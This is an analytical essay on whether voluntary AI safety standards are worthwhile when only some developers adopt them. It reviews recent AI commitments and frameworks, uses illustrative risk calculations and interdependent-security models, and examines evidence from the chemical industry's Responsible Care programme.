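# The value of voluntary safety standards when adoption is incomplete

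## What voluntary safety standards are and who has signed them

A voluntary safety standard is a written set of safety practices that an organisation may adopt but is not legally required to follow. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and biologists have all written such standards, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to write them too. Adoption is usually partial, meaning that some organisations publicly commit to the standard (adopters) while others do comparable work without it (abstainers). Both groups carry on the risky work at the same time. Whether a standard is then worth drafting and promoting is a practical question, because the same effort could go into lobbying for a law or arguing that nobody should do the work at all.

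Few AI companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so each one that stays out of a voluntary standard noticeably reduces the standard's coverage.

### Pledges, frameworks, standards and laws

People in the field use "commitment", "framework" and "standard" almost interchangeably, but the instruments differ in who writes them, who can check compliance, and what happens to an organisation that doesn't comply.

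A public pledge is a statement of intention, usually a short one. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in 2025. Wildeford uses the episode in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* to show that a company can abandon a pledge at any time with little immediate consequence.

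A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. A framework is far more detailed than a pledge, but the company that must follow it also wrote it and can change it.

A voluntary standard in the strict sense has a text that several organisations, including competitors, can adopt. With a certified technical standard, an examiner also checks compliance. For example, under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems, an outside body audits the company against the listed requirements and grants or refuses a certificate. Certification is optional unless a customer or regulator requires it. A law makes its requirements mandatory, even for companies that never adopted a voluntary standard, and sets penalties for breaking them.

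Most of the AI instruments fall between these types. The commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit were largely pledges to write a safety framework later. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet duties they already have under the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord of September 2026 consists of promises about internal organisation, and the companies are to work out the actual standards later.

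### What a standard can do besides bind

A voluntary standard binds its signatories only weakly, because they face no penalty for breaking it. But a written standard has other uses, and some of these extend to organisations that never signed. Without those other uses, a partly adopted standard would have little value.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. Only one Chinese company had signed the earlier commitments at Seoul, but Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the domestic text closely resembled the Seoul text and matched it word for word in places. The Seoul wording had evidently spread to companies that had not signed there, although adopting similar wording does not guarantee that companies act similarly.

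Auditors also need specific written requirements. They can check a company against these and report a pass or a failure, whereas to judge whether its controls are "robust" they have to invent the test. People who did not write the standard also have to be able to read it, since a company cannot adopt rules it has not seen. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the US government examines frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that by August the rules were still not public and smaller developers were complaining.

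Lawmakers can use a voluntary standard as a trial run for a law. Wildeford argues that a voluntary practice that works gives legislators some evidence that a rule will not backfire, and points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before regulators made them compulsory. This has already happened on a small scale in AI, where developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish them, as Tam notes in *United States*.

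Courts may also use a voluntary standard. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, and Wildeford argues that a common practice can count as the industry norm even if not every company follows it. That would put some pressure on companies that haven't adopted the standard, because a court could still judge them by it. Wildeford bases this argument on negligence law in general, not on a judgment against an AI developer, so the effect is plausible but untested.

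One reader replied to Wildeford that a weak commitment could be worse than none if it lulls people into thinking that somebody has dealt with the danger. The strength of that objection depends on what the commitment requires.

### The main AI instruments

Four instruments matter most for frontier AI, and the Chinese commitments belong beside them.

| Instrument | Date | Signatories | Notable absentees |
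|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023, with later rounds in September 2023 and July 2024 | 16 companies by July 2024, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16 at the start, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu; 01.AI, Magic and Nvidia had joined by February 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
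| Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China) | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu | All developers outside China |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others; xAI for the safety and security chapter only | Meta (refused), the main Chinese developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, all Chinese developers |

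The 2023 commitments covered testing before release, security and the labelling of AI-made content, and outside graders have since found wide differences in how well the sixteen companies kept them. The Seoul commitments went further. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the signatories promised to run red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protect their models' weights from theft, and publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The strongest commitment, included in the British government's announcement (mirrored by Longterm Wiki), is that in the extreme case a company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that by November 2025 all five of the leading American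 developers it tracks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks.

The missing companies vary from row to row. Meta signed in 2023, in Seoul and at the White House in 2026, and refused only the EU code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Of the five texts, the code is the most closely tied to an enforceable law. Meta's refusal is consistent with a general rule that companies sign most readily when signing has the fewest consequences for them, but one refusal is weak evidence. Microsoft and Amazon signed every text before the Accord but not the Accord itself, so the newest American text covers fewer companies than the oldest.

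### Chinese and open-weight developers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor its use, so safety practice before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on the company's servers. Meta and Mistral, two Western companies that have released open weights, have each signed some of the instruments in the table. Much of the strongest open-weight work comes from China, where companies' adoption of the standards is harder to assess.

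On paper, the leading Chinese developers have signed something comparable to the Seoul commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* include red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and internal bodies responsible for security. They also have the companies study risks from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and share the findings publicly. Zhipu also signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit, and 01.AI had signed them by the following February, as MLex (2025) reported. The domestic list does not appear to have grown. In February 2026 China Daily, summarising the International AI Safety Report, still gave the number of signatories as 17.

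Observers disagree about whether Chinese companies have followed through on their commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* argued in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A commenter on the AI Frontiers site called this misleading, saying that the "second round" was only the industry alliance's plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the first round. This answers the claim about DeepSeek better than the claim about Seoul.

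DeepSeek has since gone further. On 3 December 2026 it published its own safety framework, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes in some detail. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three levels:

- An L1 model is weaker in the relevant field than the best open-weight models already available. DeepSeek may release its weights after a safety assessment.
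- An L2 model equals or beats the best open-weight models but falls short of the frontier models that other companies keep behind controlled access. It needs further risk analysis, safeguards, and approval from a new ethics committee.
- An L3 model equals or beats those frontier models. DeepSeek may release its weights only if the committee approves and an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

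DeepSeek defines the levels by comparison with other companies' models, so if a rival with no safeguards releases a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model can move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This design makes some sense, because withholding a capability that anyone can already download achieves little. But it also gives the least careful company some influence over how much care DeepSeek's policy requires.

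Other Chinese developers have changed their releases without signing anything new. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. These moves came after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* says that the Chinese state itself imposes many of the country's safeguards. The number of Chinese signatures on voluntary texts is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, of how Chinese companies behave.

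### The White House Accord

The most recent instrument is the Accord, whose full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is a useful example because it fits on one page and leaves a great deal open. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia mainly designs chips, while the other five companies compete directly to build the strongest models.

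The wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces at length, sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company promises:

1. to run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
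2. to give an internal team the job of confirming that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
4. to name an independent committee of its board of directors, which receives the reports of both sets of auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such meetings could raise antitrust problems and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

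Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that the text has no penalty, supervising agency or certification process. It sets no criteria for who may serve as an auditor, how independent of the company the auditor must be, or what the auditor should test. The companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take their word for what an audit found. The text also doesn't specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports something serious. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the signatories were already doing, or had already promised, part of what they agreed to. This makes it harder to attribute their later actions to the Accord.

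Zuckerberg's defence, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes, was that "this is a start". There has been some movement since. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported later that month that it had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and gave the Accord its first dates. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on most of them, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds the roadmaps:

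- **By 31 December 2026** each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, announce a process for internal controls on its models, and draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.
- **By 31 January 2027** each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and an independent committee of its board is to meet and review compliance with the Accord.

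In the White House statement, the signatories "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet, though some press reports called the dates firm deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the December date is for hiring an auditor and that there is no date for finishing an audit. The "critical areas" that the controls must cover are also not yet defined. The dates still improve on the September text in one respect, because in February 2027 an outsider can ask six companies whether they have an auditor and whether a committee met, and each company will have to answer or visibly decline.

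### Compared with what?

Whether an agreement like this is worth having depends on the alternative, and the people closest to the Accord disagree about what that is.

Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is stuck on. If the realistic alternative is no federal rule at all, the Accord only has to make a few companies somewhat more careful to be worthwhile, provided it doesn't give the public enough false comfort to cancel the gain.

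A voluntary standard is much harder to justify when the alternative is a law. On 30 November 2026, two months after signing, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments and audits, and for a government power to halt a training run or forbid a launch. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that such rules amount to regulatory capture, because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. If Amodei is right and a law is achievable, a voluntary standard is useful mainly if it helps that law pass or improves it, and it does harm if legislators treat it as a reason to wait.

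The remaining alternative is to restrict a kind of work through a ban, moratorium or pause. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. According to the same Axios report, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models. Someone who thinks no known practice makes the work acceptably safe would think that a standard for doing it carefully mostly makes it seem respectable.

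So anyone who plans to write, sign or promote a voluntary standard first has to work out what would exist without it: nothing, a law, or a restriction on the work itself.

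## Estimating how much risk partial adoption removes

Much of a standard's value depends on how much risk it removes when only some developers follow it, regardless of what would exist without it. If three out of five developers adopt it, the benefit might be about three-fifths of that from full adoption, or almost none of it, depending mostly on how the developers' separate risks combine.

### How separate risks combine

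Economists treat safety of this kind as a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and without leaving less for anyone else. A stable climate is an example. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally assumed that the total supply of a public good is the sum of each community member's contribution, and he described two alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule, the total equals the smallest contribution, so the least careful member determines everyone's safety. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution, so one careful member is enough.

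Each of these rules applies to some AI risks. Accident risks mostly add up. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and notes that a second such model could double the probability. Harms to ordinary users, such as bad health advice, also add up, because they grow with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model. For these harms, the adopters' share of users matters more than their share of companies. If adopters serve 90% of users and the standard cuts the harm per user by three-quarters, it removes about two-thirds of the total harm, even if most companies don't adopt it.

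Deliberate misuse is closer to the weakest-link case. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, so four careful developers achieve little if a fifth offers the same ability without safeguards. Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to security in its September 2025 safety framework, which Williams and colleagues quote. The company said its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier AI field applied them.

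Few real cases are that stark, though. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which one lax developer would make everyone else's misuse safeguards pointless. Malicious users would have to know that the lax model exists and can do what they want. They would have to be able to switch to it easily, which may not be true of an open-weight model that takes hardware and skill to run. And combining two poorly guarded models would have to give them no more than using one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. A careful developer's safeguards therefore still stop some people, such as those who don't know where else to go. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, uses the term "weaker link" for situations like this, in which the lowest contributions matter most but the others still have some effect.

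Safety research is the best-shot case. If one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, every other developer can use it. A second company that discovers the same method adds little. Partial adoption therefore does not do much harm as long as the developer with the best method publishes it.

These rules also affect the temptation to stay out. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding (enjoying a benefit that others pay for) to be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who slacks off lowers the total for everybody, itself included, and nobody else can make up the difference. This is mildly encouraging, because the incentive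 to join is strongest where partial adoption achieves least. But a company has this incentive only if it would suffer from the harm, and one whose model helps somebody attack strangers may bear little of the loss.

### A worked example with five developers

The additive case is the easiest to put numbers on. The ones below are purely illustrative. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that the accidents are independent, meaning that an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. If the developers' annual risks are r₁ to r₅, the chance of at least one accident is one minus the chance that all five avoid one:

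Total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)(1 − r₅)

Suppose also that adopting the standard cuts a developer's risk to 0.5%.

| Situation | Chance of no accident | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 0.98⁵ = 0.904 | 9.6% |
| Three adopt, two stay at 2% | 0.995³ × 0.98² = 0.946 | 5.4% |
| All five adopt | 0.995⁵ = 0.975 | 2.5% |
| Three at 2%, two at 8% | 0.98³ × 0.92² = 0.797 | 20.3% |
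| The three adopt, two stay at 8% | 0.995³ × 0.92² = 0.834 | 16.6% |

When all the developers start equally risky, adoption by three of them cuts the total risk from 9.6% to 5.4%. That is 59% of the reduction that full adoption would bring, which is close to the share of developers that adopted.

The result is much worse if the two abstainers are reckless. If each of them carries an 8% risk, the total starts at 20.3%, and the same effort by the same three adopters lowers it only to 16.6%, because most of the risk comes from the abstainers. Persuading one abstainer to adopt would then lower the total to 9.8%, a larger reduction than the three adopters achieved together.

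Annual risks also accumulate. If they stayed constant for ten years, the three adopters would reduce the chance of at least one accident from 64% to 43% in the first case, but only from 90% to 84% in the second. With two reckless abstainers, the adopters mostly postpone an accident. The delay is still valuable if somebody uses the time to get the abstainers to adopt the standard or to pass a law.

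### How much displacement cancels the gain

The estimate so far assumes that abstainers carry on as before. But precautions take time and money, so some work, customers or influence may move from adopters to abstainers. The same formula gives the amount of this displacement that would cancel out the standard's reduction in risk.

Take the case with two reckless abstainers, and let x be the new risk at each of them. The gain disappears when the total returns to 20.3%, which means that the chance of no accident returns to 0.797:

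1. 0.995³ × (1 − x)² = 0.797
2. (1 − x)² = 0.797 ÷ 0.985 = 0.809
3. 1 − x = 0.899, so x is about 10.1%

An increase in risk from 8% to 10.1% at each abstainer therefore cancels the entire reduction that the three adopters achieved. Suppose that the five companies start with equal amounts of work and that each one's risk is proportional to the work it does. The reduction is then canceled once about 18% of the adopters' work has moved to the abstainers.

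If the abstainers instead start at 2% like everyone else, then under the same assumptions practically all of the adopters' work would have to move before the gain disappeared, because the abstainers do that work no more dangerously than the adopters did before they signed. The first question about displacement is therefore whether the abstainers are riskier, for the same amount of work, than the adopters used to be. If they aren't, displacement shrinks the gain but is unlikely to cancel it, unless competition also makes the abstainers hurry, which is the subject of race models.

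Displacement can also favor companies that adopt the standards. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and talented staff. It is unclear how large either effect is in AI, and the example shows only how large it would have to be.

Attackers can switch targets, just as customers can switch companies. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with burglar alarms. If a burglar picks one of five identical houses at random, each house has a one-in-five chance of being the target. Once three owners fit alarms and put up signs, the burglar chooses between the other two, so their chance rises to one in two while the street has as many burglaries as before. Somebody trying to steal a model's weights might likewise choose the company with the weakest visible security.

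Precautions that attackers cannot see can also protect people who haven't taken them. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so it also deters them from stealing cars without it, and the people who install it get less than a tenth of the total benefit.

*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models two ways one organisation's security can affect others. A well-protected organisation is less likely to pass on an infection, but attackers may target its neighbours instead. Splitting control of a highly interdependent system among a moderate number of organisations led to serious underinvestment in security. Splitting control tended to cause overinvestment when the links were weak, presumably because each organisation was trying to be a harder target than the others.

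### When one actor's caution depends on another's

Kunreuther and Heal's paper focuses on a further link between actors. One actor's incentive to take precautions can depend on whether the others take them. Their example is airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. A bomb in an unscreened bag may explode on a plane of the airline that checked it in, or on another carrier's plane after a transfer. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that reached the plane in London by way of Frankfurt, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it.

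In the simplest version there are two identical airlines and four quantities:

- p is the chance that an airline without screening suffers a loss from a bag it checked in itself (0.2 in the paper's example).
- q is the chance that an airline suffers a loss from a bag transferred by the other airline, if the other does not screen (0.1).
- L is the size of the loss (1000).
- c is the cost of screening (185).

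Screening removes an airline's own risk completely, but does nothing about bags from the other airline. The model also assumes that a second bomb on the same plane adds no further damage. Each airline then expects the following costs:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | c = 185 | c + qL = 285 |
| This airline does not screen | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

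If the other airline screens, this one also screens as long as the cost of screening, c, is less than the loss it would avoid, pL. Here c is 185 and pL is 200, so it screens.

If the other airline doesn't screen, the airline's expected cost is c + qL with screening and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. The factor (1 − p) appears because a transferred bomb matters only if the airline's own baggage has not already destroyed the plane. Screening is therefore worthwhile only if c is below p(1 − q)L, which is 180 here. Screening costs 185, so the airline does slightly better without it. The threshold is lower than before because an airline that pays for screening may still lose the plane to a transferred bomb.

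There are therefore two equilibria, meaning situations in which neither airline gains by changing its own choice alone. Either both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. Both airlines prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second because not screening is the sensible choice for an airline that expects the other not to screen.

What a voluntary standard could achieve in this model depends on the cost of the precaution:

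- **Below 180**, each airline screens whatever the other does, and a standard changes nothing.
- **Between 180 and 200**, each airline screens if it expects the other to. A credible public commitment could be enough, because what stands in the way is a lack of confidence in the other airline.
- **Between 200 and 280**, both would be better off if both screened, but each does better still by leaving it to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise with no penalty behind it is unlikely to last.
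- **Above 280**, screening costs more than it saves even if both airlines do it.

When an airline's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, a small incentive can lead both to screen. If screening costs 185, a fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening the better choice for an airline even if the other did not screen, and would cut each airline's expected cost from 280 to 185. An industry association could provide the incentive instead of a government. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could have required its members to screen their bags, and that each airline could have refused transferred bags from carriers that did not comply.

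The lower threshold barely changes as airlines join, because a single bomb can destroy only one plane. With ten airlines it is 180.9. In a computer network, by contrast, one infected machine can damage all the others. If none of the other machines has protection, the threshold for a network of n machines is p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L. With the same numbers and five machines it falls to about 131, and it approaches zero as the network grows. A serious AI accident may be more like a computer infection than a bomb, since one company's disaster could bring harm or a public backlash on the whole industry. If so, there is a wide range of costs at which a developer would take a precaution if other developers did too, but not on its own.

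### Tipping

When the actors are identical, the only equilibria are that everyone invests or nobody does, so partial adoption cannot last. It can last when their costs differ. With the two airlines above, one will screen and the other will not if screening costs the first less than 180 and the second more than 200. The first airline's example will not persuade the second, because screening would cost the second more than it saves even when the first screens.

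*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to firms that differ and examines tipping, where a change by one firm or a small group leads all the rest to follow. In its example, screening would cost each of two identical airlines 85, and a third airline is far more likely than either of them to pass a bomb on to another airline. While nobody screens, screening is worthwhile for the two only if it costs less than 71.25, so neither does. If the third airline starts to screen, perhaps because a regulator pressures it, the threshold for the other two rises to 90 and both start screening too.

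The change can also spread in steps. If screening costs one of the two airlines 95 instead of 85, the airline with the lower cost starts screening first after the third airline does. Its decision removes the last outside threat to the remaining airline, which raises that airline's threshold to 100, so it screens too.

Which firms adopt first matters a great deal. Heal and Kunreuther prove that, when each firm is equally likely to pass its risk to any of the others, the smallest group able to tip the rest consists of the firms that impose the most risk on others. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther 2007) adds that this group is also the cheapest to win over. This is awkward for the promoter of a standard, who will usually find careful companies easiest to recruit. Signing up three cautious developers may do less to change the others' calculations than signing up one reckless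 developer.

The model fits AI only loosely. It treats a precaution as all or nothing and assumes that it works perfectly. It also assumes that each actor bears its own loss in full, whereas a developer that causes a disaster would bear only part of the loss. This makes a developer's private threshold lower than the model implies, so a voluntary commitment would be insufficient for more precautions than the model suggests. The possibility of tipping is a reason to choose carefully which developers to approach first, but it would be rash to count on it when estimating what a standard will achieve.

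### Correlated risks, careful adopters and borrowed practices

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the five-developer example. Frontier developers train similar models in similar ways, so they may share a blind spot. At the extreme, the same hidden flaw might cause an accident at every developer whose safeguards were too weak to stop it. The total risk would then equal the highest individual risk. If all five developers started at 2%, the total would stay at 2% after three of them adopted the standard and would not fall to 0.5% until the last one joined. With independent risks, each adoption would lower the total. The three adoptions would still reduce the number of accidents in a bad year from five to two. A standard can also create some correlation, because adopters who all rely on the same test will all miss whatever it misses.

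The adopters may also have been the safest companies to begin with. A company that already meets most of a standard's requirements gives up little by signing, which was partly the case with the White House Accord. Suppose the three adopters in the example started at 1% instead of 2%, with the abstainers still at 8%. The standard then lowers the total from 17.9% to 16.6%, about a third of the gain calculated earlier. If the adopters were already at 0.5%, the standard achieves nothing directly. Comparing adopters with abstainers afterward would still make it look very effective, because the adopters are much safer. The standard's direct effect is the difference between what the adopters do now and what they would have done without it.

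Partial adoption removes more risk if abstainers copy some of the adopters' practices. Even limited copying makes a large difference when abstainers account for most of the risk. If both reckless abstainers copied enough to cut their risk from 8% to 6% each, the total would fall from 16.6% to 13.0%. That further reduction is almost as large as the one the adopters achieved by changing their own behaviour.

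Practices can spread through published research. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that advances in areas such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) eventually influence practice across the field, even if intellectual property rights restrict them for a time, because AI researchers tend to publish openly. Practices can also spread when people change jobs, since an engineer who has run an adopter's safety tests still knows how to run them after moving to an abstainer. This is plausible, but there is no good estimate of how much risk it removes, and the abstainer has to want to use what its new employee knows.

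Blomquist and colleagues also identify several obstacles. Companies that can benefit from other people's safety research have less reason to pay for their own, so there may be too little of it to borrow. Specialists who can apply published methods are scarce, and countries may keep some tools private to protect a technological lead. Safety research can be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. For example, an abstainer that borrows a technique for making its model follow instructions more reliably may end up with a safer product, or with a more powerful one that it releases sooner.

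## What voluntary schemes in other industries achieved

The five-developer example was based on the assumption that adopting a standard cuts a company's risk by three-quarters. Researchers have tried to measure such effects using records from older industries. Four schemes are especially useful: Responsible Care, a code of conduct in the chemical industry; ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management; INPO, the institute through which American nuclear operators inspect one another; and a protocol for companies that make DNA to order. The results are mixed, and even within Responsible Care, the evidence on pollution and accidents leads to opposite conclusions.

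### Who joined and what joining changed

A simple comparison of members with non-members mixes two effects. The selection effect is the difference that already existed between the companies that chose to join and those that didn't, just as people in hospital were generally sicker than other people before they were admitted. The treatment effect is the change that joining caused, and only this effect counts in a standard's favour.

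Voluntary schemes can attract both careful and careless companies. Careful companies that give up little by joining make a scheme look better than it is, as in the five-developer example. Careless companies may also join, because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) calls this adverse selection and lists it alongside moral hazard, where members sign and then skimp because nobody can see what they do, and free riding by outsiders on the industry's better reputation.

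Choosing at random which companies join a scheme would be the cleanest way to isolate the effect of joining, but none of the studies below could do that. They used statistical substitutes, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Responsible Care: pollution

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

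The scheme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered how companies should organise their work but set no targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender, but it had never done so when the study came out in 2000, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

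King and Lenox could study the scheme because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they are members. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, which owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type.

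Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they also polluted more than other companies of their type. That fits the idea that companies joined for protection, although King and Lenox acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully.

To estimate the treatment effect, they used a model that in outline looks like this:

Yearly improvement = effect of the firm's measured traits + δ × membership + unexplained remainder

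Membership is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so δ is the extra improvement associated with being a member. The estimate was negative, which means members cleaned up more slowly than comparable non-members. But the model corrects only for measured traits, such as size and past emissions, so if members differed in some other way, δ would reflect that too.

King and Lenox therefore ran a second version with fixed effects, which give each firm its own baseline and so remove the influence of permanent differences between firms. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But this estimate relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. King and Lenox concluded that the scheme had probably not helped its members improve, and were cautious about saying it had made them worse.

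After 1990 the industry as a whole cleaned up faster than before, but the acceleration came from non-members, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned the attention of campaigners and neighbours towards companies outside it. If so, the standard did some good by prompting non-members to improve, but this would look like failure in a comparison of members with non-members. Public pressure on the industry was also growing anyway, so the acceleration may have had other causes.

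Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection differently, using instrumental variables to study 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects pollution only through membership. They used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants, so pressure at one plant can make another plant a member. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the study, gives the example of the chemical company Dow. Local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push the company into Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't otherwise affect the Louisiana plant's emissions, so if those emissions change, membership is the likely cause.

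By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to a comparable non-member's. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The method fails if a firm that learns to clean up one plant uses the same technique at its others, because problems in New Jersey would then affect pollution in Louisiana regardless of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that such spillovers didn't happen and tested this assumption statistically. The size of the increase is also uncertain. In the earlier draft, which had a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to plant size, they mostly found no effect and saw an increase only in some versions of the model. Neither version, nor the study by King and Lenox, shows any sign that membership reduced pollution on average.

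### Responsible Care: accidents and audits

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using pollution-related regulatory pressure as the instrument, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched each member with a non-member that had a similar estimated likelihood of joining, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods point to fewer accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, because matching can't correct for unrecorded differences between plants, and an instrument can mislead if it affects accidents other than through membership.

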